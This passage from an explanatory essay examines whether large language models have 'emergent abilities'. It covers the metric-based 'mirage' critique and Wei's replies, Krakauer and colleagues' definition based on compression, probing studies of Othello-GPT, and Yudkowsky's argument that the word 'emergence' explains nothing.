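Most readers would call the last step a jump, but the formula gives it a value far below 100, and below even the looser standard of 20 that Berti and colleagues propose. The value is low because the scores were already doubling before the jump, which raises the median step. The example therefore poorly fits Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence, in which scores stay near chance until the threshold. Still, someone who extrapolated the doubling would have expected 40% and been badly wrong.

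The formula can also give a high score to a trivial improvement. Four models that score 5%, 5.01%, 5.02% and 6% get an emergence score of 100, because the median step is only 0.01, even though the total improvement is one percentage point. A cut-off on this scale therefore can't separate important jumps from trivial ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the score only suggests emergence, so they repeated the survey using Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities. This is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a cut-off and uses the judgement of a researcher who believes in emergence. The labelled abilities appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics. Two all-or-nothing metrics, exact string match and the multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of them.

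However, the 92% figure does not by itself show that scoring causes the jumps. If BIG-bench applied these two metrics to most of its tasks, they would account for most of the emergent ones even if scoring had no effect. This is plausible because several of the 39 metrics are specialised, such as a score for gender bias. Testing the claim requires comparing how often jumps appear in tasks with these two metrics and in tasks with other metrics.

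A more direct check used LaMDA, a Google model family whose outputs were available through BIG-bench. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored tasks on which LaMDA seemed to show emergence under the multiple-choice grade, using the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. According to Berti and colleagues, the check covered only three tasks, and on one of them, about Swahili proverbs, LaMDA showed no emergence under the original metric either.

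Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some jumps may be due to chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and results from about ten model families. Their paper puts the number of combinations at about a million, although the three figures multiply to 88,000. Even among 88,000 curves, some will jump by chance. This is a reason to distrust a single odd curve on an obscure task, but it can hardly explain GPT-3's 80% score on three-digit addition.

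### Jumps made on purpose

If scoring can create a jump, researchers should be able to produce one deliberately. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt abilities.

For the paper "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", researchers trained small autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it, on CIFAR100, a standard set of photographs. The average error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a new metric, the share of test images with an error below a fixed cut-off. For some cut-offs, that share stayed low and then rose sharply with network size, much like a published curve for a BIG-bench task on the periodic table.

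The researchers got similar results with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single images increased steadily with network size, but the ability seemed to emerge when the researchers gave credit only for classifying every image in a sequence correctly. They got the same effect with an older kind of network classifying handwritten digits.

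Miranda described these experiments to AIhub as interventions, in which the researchers change only the metric and observe the effect. The experiments prove that a harsh metric is enough to make smooth progress look abrupt, but not that this happened in any particular language model, since similar curves may have different causes.

### Whether near misses should count

Wei replied in 2023 that people often want exactly correct answers. If someone asks a chatbot for 15 + 23, the only useful answer is 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit doesn't show whether the model can add, and any rule for how much credit to give would be arbitrary. Benchmarks also influence what researchers try to improve, so he thinks they should measure the behaviour people care about.

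Miranda takes the opposite view. A school pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks, because one slip doesn't prove that the pupil can't do arithmetic. The two views address different questions, since partial credit indicates how far a model has come in learning a method, while exact match indicates whether anyone can rely on its answers. Schaeffer and colleagues concede in their limitations that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they know of no studies on whether human judgement has its own thresholds.

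Forecasting depends on whether the gradual measure can predict the abrupt one. Wei accepted that a measure that could do this would be very significant, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that one existed. He and his colleagues had found that loss improved in small models whose accuracy was still near chance, but this did not let them predict when accuracy would rise. He said a successful forecast would involve measuring loss and accuracy in a set of small models, extrapolating the loss to a large model, and converting that loss into an exact-match score. The last step is difficult because errors cluster, so models with the same average p can have very different exact-match scores.

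Wei's objection that nobody could predict emergent abilities was fair in 2023 but is weaker now that researchers have developed ways to do so. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that measures success rates too low for an ordinary test to detect and uses results from small models to predict a larger model's probability of solving a task. Another group fine-tuned small models on a task, which shifts the point at which the ability emerges, and used the size of the shift to estimate where it would emerge without fine-tuning.

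He also gave cases that the formula doesn't seem to cover. On a BIG-bench task whose answers are words in the International Phonetic Alphabet, even the loss, a continuous metric, has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. On some other tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes before suddenly improving. If p rises with scale, p^L must rise too, so a harsh metric alone can't make steady progress look like a decline.

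Critics had also blamed the logarithmic horizontal axis and the shortage of intermediate-sized models for the apparent jumps. Wei redrew one of the plots on an ordinary axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He granted that a dense enough series of models would probably show continuous improvement, since adding one parameter to a million-parameter model is unlikely to raise its accuracy from 50% to 90%. But he argued that extrapolating from the flat part of the accuracy curve would still give the wrong forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues could agree and recommend extrapolating p instead.

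### From "some" to "none"

Schaeffer and colleagues concluded only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages", and wrote that nothing in their paper should be read as a claim that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also discussed a rival explanation, in which the scaling law has a break, and accepted that the two explanations could be true of different abilities.

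Their evidence supports this modest version well. For two kinds of arithmetic in one model family, and for two or three multiple-choice tasks in another, the apparent suddenness depended on the metric. Small models' accuracy on the larger test was low but not zero, which weakens the claim that they lack the ability altogether. A jump reported under exact match alone is therefore not enough to show that the model changed abruptly. Concluding that no ability is emergent would require showing that jumps also disappear under continuous metrics on the remaining tasks, and Wei's phonetic-alphabet example suggests that at least one does not.

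Publicity for the paper went further than the paper itself. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from the university where the three worked, dropped the question mark from the paper's title. In it, Schaeffer said there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". This is emergence in the older philosophical sense, which the experiments did not examine, because they compared small models with large ones and not a network with its neurons. The article also concluded that nobody needs to worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence, because people should be able to see it coming. They could do so only if somebody was already tracking the right abilities with a sufficiently sensitive metric.

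The essay *Why science fiction scenarios of AI's emergent behavior are likely to remain fictional* also cites the paper, and compares exact match to a combination lock, which opens only when every number is right. The comparison is apt, but it also supports Wei, because a burglar cares only about whether the lock opens. The House Science Committee's claim that later research had "debunked" emergent abilities has no basis in what Schaeffer and colleagues wrote about their own results.

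Research papers differ in how broadly they state this view. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) reports as a finding that the sharp emergence of capabilities is "largely driven by" nonlinear metrics, which extends a result about some tasks to most of them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out genuine discontinuities, and looks for some using continuous measures. Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at Anthropic, praised the analysis of multi-step tasks when he spoke to Quanta Magazine (2024) but added, "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage." *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on the internal workings of models, draws on later experiments and reaches the same conclusion.

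*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) sets out a test that could decide individual cases. A researcher rescores a benchmark with a continuous metric, fits a curve to the scores of models below the threshold, and predicts the model size at which the original score should rise sharply. If the prediction is right, the choice of metric explains the jump. A break in the continuous scores would be evidence of a real discontinuity.

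### How teaching texts of 2026 present it

The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* reports the argument that emergent abilities might be a mirage, then states without qualification that underlying measures, such as the probability of the correct token, follow a smooth and predictable power law. The argument's derivation assumes this power law, which may not hold for a particular task. The textbook's section on emergence omits both this caveat and Wei's reply, so a student would learn that there is a dispute but read only one side's reasons.

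Slides for a Stanford reading group, ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), put this more bluntly, giving the paper's answer to "Is this real?" as "no". The final slide is more cautious. It raises doubts about whether the capabilities people care about are smooth functions of token probabilities, and notes that the whole argument requires an underlying scaling law and that sharp thresholds are common in mathematics. For example, if someone keeps adding random links between many points, groups in which every point is linked to every other appear rather abruptly at a certain density of links, however anyone scores them.

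*Emergent abilities, prompting, and in-context learning* (Zhong, 2026), a lecture for a university statistics course, still introduces emergence as a phase transition that is difficult to predict. It mentions the mirage paper at the end, as a critique under "open problems", next to the question of what emergence really is.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives the most practical treatment. It recommends checking the metric first in any claim of emergence. It also advises researchers to use a continuous score where they can, analyse easy and hard questions separately, vary the prompts and remove the solved examples from them, and look for changes inside the model that come before the visible jump.

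## The view that emergence requires a simpler description of the system

Both sides of the mirage dispute look for emergence in the shape of a performance curve. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think this is the wrong place to look. They consider emergence a sound scientific concept that most AI researchers misapply, and they would reserve the word for cases where a model succeeds at a task by using new, simplified internal representations. The referee who objected to the name "emergent misalignment" cited their paper.

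### Coarse-graining and screening off

Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description of a system with a few totals or averages. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules. A complete description would need six numbers for each molecule, three for position and three for momentum. Fluid dynamics treats the air as a continuous substance and uses only bulk quantities such as mass and pressure.

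This works because the bulk quantities "screen off" the molecules: once an engineer knows the bulk quantities, further facts about individual molecules don't improve the prediction. In terms of probability:

P(future flow | bulk quantities and every molecule) ≈ P(future flow | bulk quantities)

Physicists call a theory that uses only such large-scale variables an effective theory. It saves a lot of work. Engineers can build a bridge without using quantum mechanics, and economists can forecast recessions from unemployment and interest rates without tracking every person, although Krakauer and colleagues admit that the economic theories are imperfect.

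On this view, emergence doesn't require a sudden change. The random fluctuations in a gas shrink roughly with the square root of the number of molecules, from about 10% for a hundred molecules to 0.1% for a million. The description in terms of pressure therefore gets steadily better as molecules are added, with no threshold at which it starts to apply. A sudden change also doesn't prove emergence. A computer program may fail completely until the programmer writes its final loop and then work perfectly, but nothing in it has reorganised itself. So Schaeffer and colleagues could be right about every curve they redrew without settling whether any ability is emergent.

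### Five conditions

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and write that the term "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold. They also discuss possible evidence for each condition from neural networks.

| Condition | Example outside AI | Possible example in a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling: adding more parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description | Birds that each follow three simple rules form a flock that avoids obstacles together | A language model's error drops as it acquires an internal representation of syntax |
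| Criticality: the system reorganises rapidly at a critical point | A metal becomes magnetic when it cools below a certain temperature | The statistics of an image network's weights change in kind at a particular point |
| Compression: the system itself works with a simplified representation | The senses pass on common features and leave out redundant detail | A network trained on lists of Othello moves represents the board |
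| Novel bases: the system finds a small "alphabet" from which it can build everything else | Cells in the visual system respond to a spot that differs from its surroundings, and together they encode whole images | Image networks develop features that line up in regular patterns from layer to layer |
| Generalisation: abilities from one task help with different tasks | The brain uses its maps of space for information that isn't spatial | A language model continues a series of numbers from a physical system without fine-tuning |

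The evidence in the last column is uneven. The result about criticality was still unpublished when Krakauer and colleagues cited it. It concerns double descent, in which the error on new data falls as networks grow, then rises, then falls again. The researchers don't accept double descent alone as a sign of emergence, because fitting straight lines or polynomials to data can produce it too. They were persuaded by the accompanying change in how the network encoded its data. Grokking raises a similar question about what changes inside a network when its performance on new cases improves.

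### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

If screening off were enough for emergence, every engineered device would count as emergent. Someone typing on a laptop can ignore the voltages in its circuits, but people don't usually call the word processor emergent, because its designers intended its behaviour. Quartz, by contrast, produces a voltage under pressure even though nobody designed or trained its silicon and oxygen atoms to do this.

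Krakauer and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, typical of physics and chemistry, many simple parts following simple rules produce complex structure. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system absorbs structure from a complex environment, as organisms, brains, economies and language models do.

Knowledge-in systems need stronger evidence because their structure may have come from the environment. Suppose a network correctly answers all 10,000 sums of two numbers between 0 and 99. It may have found a short procedure for addition, or it may have stored 10,000 answers. Its score would be the same either way, so we could only tell which it did by examining the network or testing it on larger numbers. Training also adjusts each weight individually, whereas the molecules of a gas are interchangeable. Krakauer and colleagues add that claims of emergence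 get weaker as the training text contains more information about the world. In the extreme case, a model would have an internal variable for every external one and wouldn't need to simplify anything.

The boundary between the two kinds of emergence isn't always clear, although the classification of language models is not in doubt. One unclear case is Turing patterns, the stripes and spirals that form when two chemicals spread at different speeds. Turing's equations are about as simple as those of a gas, but Krakauer and colleagues classify the patterns as knowledge-in emergence because evolution produced the chemicals' interactions in living things. The label therefore depends on the history of the parts as well as on how they behave.

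### The board inside Othello-GPT

Their main test case for compression is a small network that learned the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in Othello, using 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "C4", and did not include the rules or the board's layout, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4. On games outside the training data, the model's top-rated move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, they chose one of the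 four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some fact from a network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce while processing an input. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, got the state of a square (black, white or empty) wrong at least 20% of the time. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, had an error rate as low as 1.7%.

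*Agentic Large Language Models* raises the objection that a nonlinear probe might work out the board by itself from the information about the moves that the network retains. The original experiment partly answers this, because the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained copy of the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) answers it more fully. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, with over 99% accuracy. Linear probes for black and white could not read the board in this form, because a black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. Recovering a disc's colour requires combining whose disc it is with whose turn it is in a way that a weighted sum cannot.

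A probe could read the board from the network's activations even if the network didn't use that information to predict moves. To test whether it did, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. Predictions made without the edit averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the same legal moves. The method also worked on positions that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 errors. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

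### A compact model or a bag of heuristics

Krakauer and colleagues accept Othello-GPT as a possible example of emergence but give two reasons for doubt. One is that there was "only weak evidence" that the board representation caused the network's legal moves. This understates the results of the interventions. When researchers changed one disc in the representation, the predicted moves changed as the rules of Othello require, even in positions unlike anything in the training data. This would be hard to explain if the network didn't use the representation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes the interventions to confirm a causal role, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the network a "compelling affirmative example" of an internal model of outside events.

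There is better evidence that the representation isn't the whole mechanism. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the network often computed the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the complete board. Near the end of a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. Editing the represented board still changed the predictions in these positions, which suggests that the network uses more than one method at once.

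Their other doubt is about compression. They cite a study which claimed that Othello-GPT's internal model was a large "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb that each cover a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these rules, taken from that study. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a certain neuron pushes the representation towards B4, C4 and D4 belonging to that player. The rule checks whether the squares are occupied but not whose discs are on them, so it is sometimes wrong and other neurons have to correct it. It also applies to only one row, whereas a person would learn a single rule for trapping discs and apply it everywhere.

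Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. Short decision trees, or sequences of yes-or-no questions about the board, predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 fairly well. Switching off the neurons linked to one pattern of discs made the network less likely to predict the move that the pattern allowed. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the move legal. The effect was specific to the pattern but far from complete, so the network must have other ways of finding the move. The remaining neurons in the layer seem to take part in more distributed computation, and Singh and colleagues cite circuits for flipping discs that don't use local rules.

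The objection concerns how the network works out the board, while Krakauer and colleagues' minimum standard concerns whether the board makes further detail unnecessary. Players can often reach the same position by different sequences of moves, and the legal next moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is, so the board is a good coarse-grained summary of a game. Editing a disc in the network's representation bypasses the rules that normally set it, and the predictions follow the edited disc. Othello-GPT can therefore use a compact summary even if it arrives at that summary by thousands of clumsy rules. However, the summary doesn't make all other detail unnecessary, because of the separate method the network appears to use late in the game.

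More recent experiments support the claim that the representation is compact. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on ordinary Othello mixed with games that had different rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Probe directions from ordinary Othello worked almost as well for editing the network's board in this variant as directions found for the variant itself, so the network had not built two separate boards. Another variant kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The directions for the two versions had a similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means identical, but a rotation raised it to 0.98. Random directions reached only 0.68 after the same treatment. The shared structure therefore didn't depend on the names of the squares. These networks had trained on 20 million games of each variant, so the experiments don't show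 generalisation to an unfamiliar game.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of the probes' success required a representation of flipped discs. He trained classifiers on who had placed each disc, leaving out later changes of colour. They classified 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty, while his linear probe of the network scored 74%, so that probe's score is no evidence that the network represents the real board. With "mine" and "theirs" as the labels, the classifiers scored 81% and the linear probe almost 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the classifiers' score and a perfect one. This is good evidence that the network tracks flips, and does so in the form Nanda and colleagues described.

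*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) examines the AI researcher Andrew Ng's use of the Othello work to support the claim that language models "build world models", and warns against drawing too broad a conclusion from that work. The experiments show that training gave the network a board representation which it uses to predict moves, but not that the trained network could form a new representation for a game it had never encountered.

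### How generalisation relates to emergence

Krakauer and colleagues use "generalisation" more strictly than most machine-learning researchers do, to mean success in situations that differ qualitatively from earlier experience. A low error rate on a held-out test set from the same source would not be enough. They argue that emergence can explain such success, because a system that has reduced its experience to a few abstract variables can apply them to unfamiliar cases. Othello-GPT's predictions for impossible positions fit this explanation well, because a network that predicts from a representation of the board can handle positions that no stored game could contain.

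But they also write that very few features of language models, in a range that runs "through to generalization", have much to do with emergence in any technical sense. They think the more familiar ideas of learning, inference, compression and perhaps development describe these features adequately. They therefore treat generalisation as a condition for emergence while also saying that it mostly has little to do with emergence.

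The two statements are compatible if the first means only that a simplified internal description helps a model to generalise, not that every model that generalises has one. A model without one may have seen similar examples in training, or it may rely on a shortcut that happens to work on the test. Krakauer and colleagues raise both possibilities and note that outsiders usually don't know what was in a language model's training data. Generalisation would then be a reason to look for emergence inside a model, and the familiar terms would be enough until somebody found it.

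Their list of conditions doesn't strictly require a simpler description. They conclude that researchers may claim emergence when "one or more" of the five conditions hold, and the fifth requires only that abilities learned on one task help with different tasks. A model that got better at summarising after training on translation would qualify, even if nobody had looked inside it. But they also call a predictive, compressed description the "minimum and necessary" sign of emergence. Their position is consistent only if such a description is always required and the other conditions are supporting evidence.

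Compression causes a similar problem, because it is both a condition for emergence and one of the familiar ideas that are supposed to make the word unnecessary. The difference must be that people can use an emergent description without unpacking it. Physicists can make predictions directly from the pressure of a gas, which is a compressed description, whereas a reader has to unpack a ZIP file of a novel to follow the plot. A researcher who claims emergence has to demonstrate separately that the compressed description can be used directly.

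Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator contains many efficient methods but can't adapt any of them to a new purpose. Physicists, by contrast, have extended the inverse square law by analogy from gravity to electricity and sound. Krakauer and colleagues consider this ability to do more with less the mark of intelligence, and regard it as unproven in language models.

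### Emergence as what nobody can derive

Havlík agrees with Krakauer and colleagues that the definition by scale is inadequate. He calls it "too phenomenological", meaning that it describes the curves and ignores the mechanisms behind them. If researchers had only ever built large models, he argues, they would have no small models for comparison and couldn't call any ability emergent by scale, but the abilities would still exist and need an explanation. He also denies that emergence has to be sudden. Unlike Krakauer and colleagues, he concludes that the abilities of language models are already emergent, without any need to find a simpler description.

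Havlík's argument starts from the nonlinear functions inside neural networks. If every layer were linear, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a single layer could do the same calculation. Nonlinear systems can also be extremely sensitive to small changes. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing one initial weight by about 0.0000000001 affected the trained network as much as choosing all the initial weights afresh. He infers that nobody can derive a network's abilities from its neurons, and that the only way to discover them is to train the network and see. This resembles Bedau's weak emergence. He argues that the same principle applies throughout physics, chemistry and biology, so networks that satisfy it must have emergent abilities too.

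The experiment on initial weights is weaker support than it seems. It shows that nobody can predict exactly which network training will produce. But networks that start from different random weights usually reach a similar loss, and scaling laws would be of little use if they didn't. The overall behaviour of a system, such as a gas, can be quite predictable even when its details are not.

The main disagreement is about what an explanation of a model's behaviour would prove. Havlík discusses researchers who traced changes inside a language model as it began to generalise, hoping to demystify the emergence of generalisation. He replies that nobody could deduce the model's generalisation from a description of its individual neurons, however detailed, and that this gap is what emergence is. For Krakauer and colleagues, finding a few internal variables that predict the model's behaviour is what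 would establish emergence. Singh and colleagues' results weaken Havlík's case, at least for Othello-GPT. The rules they extracted from individual neurons successfully predicted which moves would become less likely when particular neurons were switched off.

The two standards can give different results for gases. Havlík cites philosophers who doubt that anyone can derive the laws of heat and pressure entirely from the behaviour of molecules. If they are right, those laws are emergent by both standards. If someone did derive them, Havlík would lose his reason for calling pressure emergent, but Krakauer and colleagues would still call it emergent because it would still be the simpler way to predict what the gas will do.

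He also quotes OpenAI researchers comparing scaling laws to the ideal gas law. A scaling law doesn't include individual weights, so it looks like the kind of effective theory that Krakauer and colleagues want. But they treat regular scaling as a baseline and look for emergence where scaling stops being regular. A scaling law relates the losses of many networks and doesn't describe how any one of them solves a problem, so it can't provide the internal evidence that Krakauer and colleagues require.

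### Whether physics should set the meaning

Krakauer and colleagues themselves write that emergence has no single accepted definition. The word's meaning had changed several times before physicists revived it, and machine-learning researchers changed the meaning of "generalisation" without causing much confusion about what a test set measures. Researchers in a new discipline can reasonably redefine a word if they state their definition, as Wei and colleagues did, and physicists have no special right to overrule it.

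But AI researchers often borrow the older concept's associations along with the word. Many, for example, compare jumps in ability to phase transitions. A phase transition in water depends on a simple quantity such as temperature, and the molecules reorganise. Krakauer and colleagues object that "scale" in language models combines hugely varied text with billions of interdependent parameters, and that a jump in accuracy doesn't show that anything inside the network has reorganised. This criticism is fair wherever a claim depends on the comparison with physics. It doesn't apply to someone who reports only that a 70-billion-parameter model passes a test that a 7-billion-parameter model fails, because the scores are enough to support that claim.

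The stricter standard is also difficult to apply. Othello-GPT has about 25 million parameters, and researchers knew from the rules of the game that they should look for a board. Nobody has such a list of variables for a language model that writes an essay or gives legal advice. Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who found that describing a model's mechanisms faithfully seemed to require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". Those mechanisms may have no simpler description, in which case the abilities they produce are not emergent by this standard, or they may have one that nobody has found yet. Krakauer and colleagues therefore describe the existing evidence for emergence in language models as provocative but incomplete.

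## The view that the word emergence explains nothing

Krakauer and colleagues would let researchers use "emergence" once they have found a simpler description inside a model. Other critics see little use for the word at all. They complain that calling an ability emergent doesn't explain it, and that nobody has shown that language models have emergent abilities in the sense that makes the claim interesting. People often confuse these complaints, but they need separate answers, because a word can describe something real without explaining it, and researchers can use an explanatory word without evidence that it applies.

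### Yudkowsky's test

The best-known version of the complaint that emergence explains nothing comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), written before large language models existed, he compared emergence to phlogiston, a substance that burning objects supposedly released, and to vitalism, the theory that living things depend on a special life force. He thought emergence would look just as empty in hindsight.

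He started from the usual definition of emergence, in which a system's high-level behaviour arises from the interaction of many low-level elements. Taken literally, this covers everything larger than a quark. In his view, calling a market crash emergent is therefore about as informative as saying that it isn't a quark.

Yudkowsky mainly objected to people offering the sentence "Intelligence is an emergent phenomenon" as an explanation of intelligence. Accepting it allows no new predictions about how minds behave and leaves intelligence as mysterious as before. He had no objection to "emerges from" when a specific model follows. For example, gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime, and general relativity describes how. The explanation is in the theory, so "is caused by" would work just as well as "arises from", and a noun such as "arisence" would not explain gravity by itself.

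He suggested deleting the word "emergent" from any sentence that contains it, or replacing it with "magical". "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" then becomes "a product of neurons firing" or "a magical product of neurons firing". He thought we learn equally little from all three versions about how intelligence behaves.

The same test works for any word that people use to explain something:

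1. Delete the word and see whether the sentence loses information.
2. Replace it with "magical" and ask whether anyone would now expect to observe something different.
3. If the word stands for a specific model, state the model and judge its predictions.

A doctor who blames a patient's sleeplessness on insomnia has only renamed the problem. Coffee would be a testable explanation, because the patient can give it up and see what happens. Saying that a model answered correctly "because it generalised" only renames the success, as does saying "because the ability emerged".

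Calling GPT-3's three-digit addition emergent means, on Wei and colleagues' definition, that smaller models can't do the sums. Deleting "emergent" or replacing it with "magical" loses that information. The word doesn't explain why the largest model succeeds, but Wei and colleagues didn't claim that it did.

### What the word rules out

Many readers replied that they had never taken "emergent" as an explanation. They used it for order that comes from many interacting parts and not from a designer or central controller. This use does affect what people should expect. If a crash caused a traffic jam, a driver stuck in it will find a wreck and closed lanes further on. If the jam is emergent, the driver will get to the end and find nothing there. Learning that the queen doesn't control a bee colony was also informative, because people used to think she did.

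This reply answers the complaint where design or central control is a serious possibility. It is less useful for language models, because nobody thinks an engineer wrote GPT-3's method of addition by hand.

Another reader offered superconductivity, in which a cold material carries current without resistance, and ferromagnetism as perfect examples of emergence. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the problem was that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism were emergent too. Someone replied that a non-superconducting object is made of smaller non-superconducting pieces, so nothing new appears when they come together.

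Yudkowsky and his critic may have been talking about different things. Yudkowsky was right to call "non-superconductivity" emergent if it means ordinary conduction, which also depends on many particles acting together, but his critic was right if it means only the absence of superconductivity. Ordinary conduction makes the stronger case for Yudkowsky, because a physicist who knows only that a metal's electrical behaviour is emergent can't tell whether a current will meet resistance. However, many useful categories have the same limitation. For example, knowing that an animal is a mammal doesn't tell us whether it can swim.

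### Definitions offered in its defence

In *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, the blogger DragonGod tried to show that emergence makes predictions. He called a property of a system emergent if it arises from the interaction of the parts and no part has it to any degree. If consciousness is an emergent property of the brain, then no single neuron is even slightly conscious, and finding a conscious neuron would refute the claim. The consciousness of a hive mind whose members were each conscious would not be emergent.

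He compared "emergent" to "recursive". Quicksort, a method of sorting a list, is recursive because it applies itself to smaller parts of the list. Knowing this isn't enough to write the program, but it narrows down what the program could be.

A commenter objected that the definition covers far too much. A human brain's weight of over a kilogram would be emergent, because no neuron weighs that much, and so would a computer's ability to run Windows. Definitions that require "radical novelty" or a property of a "different kind" exclude such cases, but those phrases are as vague as the word they are meant to clarify. Without them, the claim about consciousness means only that brains are conscious and neurons aren't, which most people already believed. DragonGod's definition therefore yields a prediction, but rarely a new one. The comparison with recursion is also weak, because "recursive" describes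 a particular procedure, while "emergent" means only that the parts interact somehow.

By 2009 Yudkowsky was complaining that people kept telling him about the useful meaning of emergence, "and it's a different meaning every time". He was replying to the programmer Eric Raymond, who called intelligence emergent to mean that it couldn't be explained using only neurons and groups of neurons. DragonGod considered this equivalent to his own definition, but the two differ on the brain's weight. It is emergent by DragonGod's definition because no atom weighs a kilogram, but not by Raymond's, because adding up the atoms' weights explains it completely. Yudkowsky's remedy was to make people say what they meant without using the word.

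One of the original essay's readers tried to make the idea mathematical. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of it. On this proposal, a system of n identical parts is emergent if a good approximation of the whole is much simpler than n separate descriptions of a part:

K(approximation of the system) ≪ n × K(one part)

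This would make emergence a matter of degree, since the gap between the two sides can be larger or smaller. But a plain wall of a million identical bricks would easily qualify as emergent, because a program can describe it by describing one brick and repeating it. Krakauer and colleagues' standard is better because it also requires the simpler description to predict what the system will do.

The argument continued in 2025, when another blogger proposed a clearer definition and argued that emergence is a pattern that recurs in different fields. Understanding one case could then help people predict another by analogy. If those predictions succeeded, this version would pass Yudkowsky's test. A critic replied that giving a better concept the old name doesn't answer criticism of the old concept. The critic is right about the sentence Yudkowsky attacked, which explained nothing however carefully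 later writers define their terms. But Yudkowsky also dismissed emergence in general as "the junk food of curiosity", and a definition that produced good predictions would be evidence against that.

Others accused him of choosing weak opponents. When he criticised vitalism he quoted Lord Kelvin, a leading nineteenth-century physicist, but in the essay on emergence he named nobody. One of his defenders searched online for "the power of emergence" and quickly found an interview in which Steven Johnson, who wrote a popular book on the subject, called emergence "something magical that happens in certain systems". Johnson then described ants that follow simple rules without knowing what the colony needs, so he was at least sketching a mechanism. The accusation is about how common the mistake is, which one interview can't settle, but anyone who makes the mistake is still wrong even if it is rare.

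### Looking back and looking ahead

Kulbashian's essay *"Emergence" isn't an explanation, it's a prayer* applies the complaint to AI and distinguishes two uses of the word. People use "emergence" to describe something they have already observed, as when they say that consciousness emerged from neurons. They also use it to predict, as when they expect intelligence to arise from enough artificial neurons. Kulbashian argues that the past cases don't justify the prediction, because the word doesn't specify which properties will appear or when. He thinks AI researchers who can't explain something like empathy are tempted to assume it will emerge with more time and complexity, which lets them avoid admitting that their theory has failed.

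This criticism is fair when someone offers nothing beyond "it will emerge". It is less fair to forecasts based on a record of earlier models. Wei can't say which abilities further scaling will bring, but he expects some to appear, and that expectation could turn out to be wrong. Kulbashian also claims that emergent properties can't be predicted from the lower level, even in principle. That is true only on some definitions, and Bedau's and Chalmers's definitions of weak emergence don't require it.

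Kulbashian also applies the deletion exercise to McClelland's review of emergence in cognitive science. One sentence in the review describes an "emergent tendency" to perceive strings of letters more easily when they fit English spelling patterns. As Kulbashian says, the sentence loses little without "emergent". But it also states that the system has no explicit rules of spelling, which is a specific claim that researchers can check, so McClelland isn't using the adjective in place of an explanation.

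### Learned properties and larger models

Another complaint about the word concerns evidence rather than mystery. *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2024), by Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen and Sasha Luccioni, then at the AI company Hugging Face, examines five common claims about language models, including the claim that they have "emergent properties". Rogers and Luccioni did not call the claims completely false, but argued that researchers repeat them without the necessary caveats. They found at least four senses of "emergent" in research papers and considered the evidence for each.

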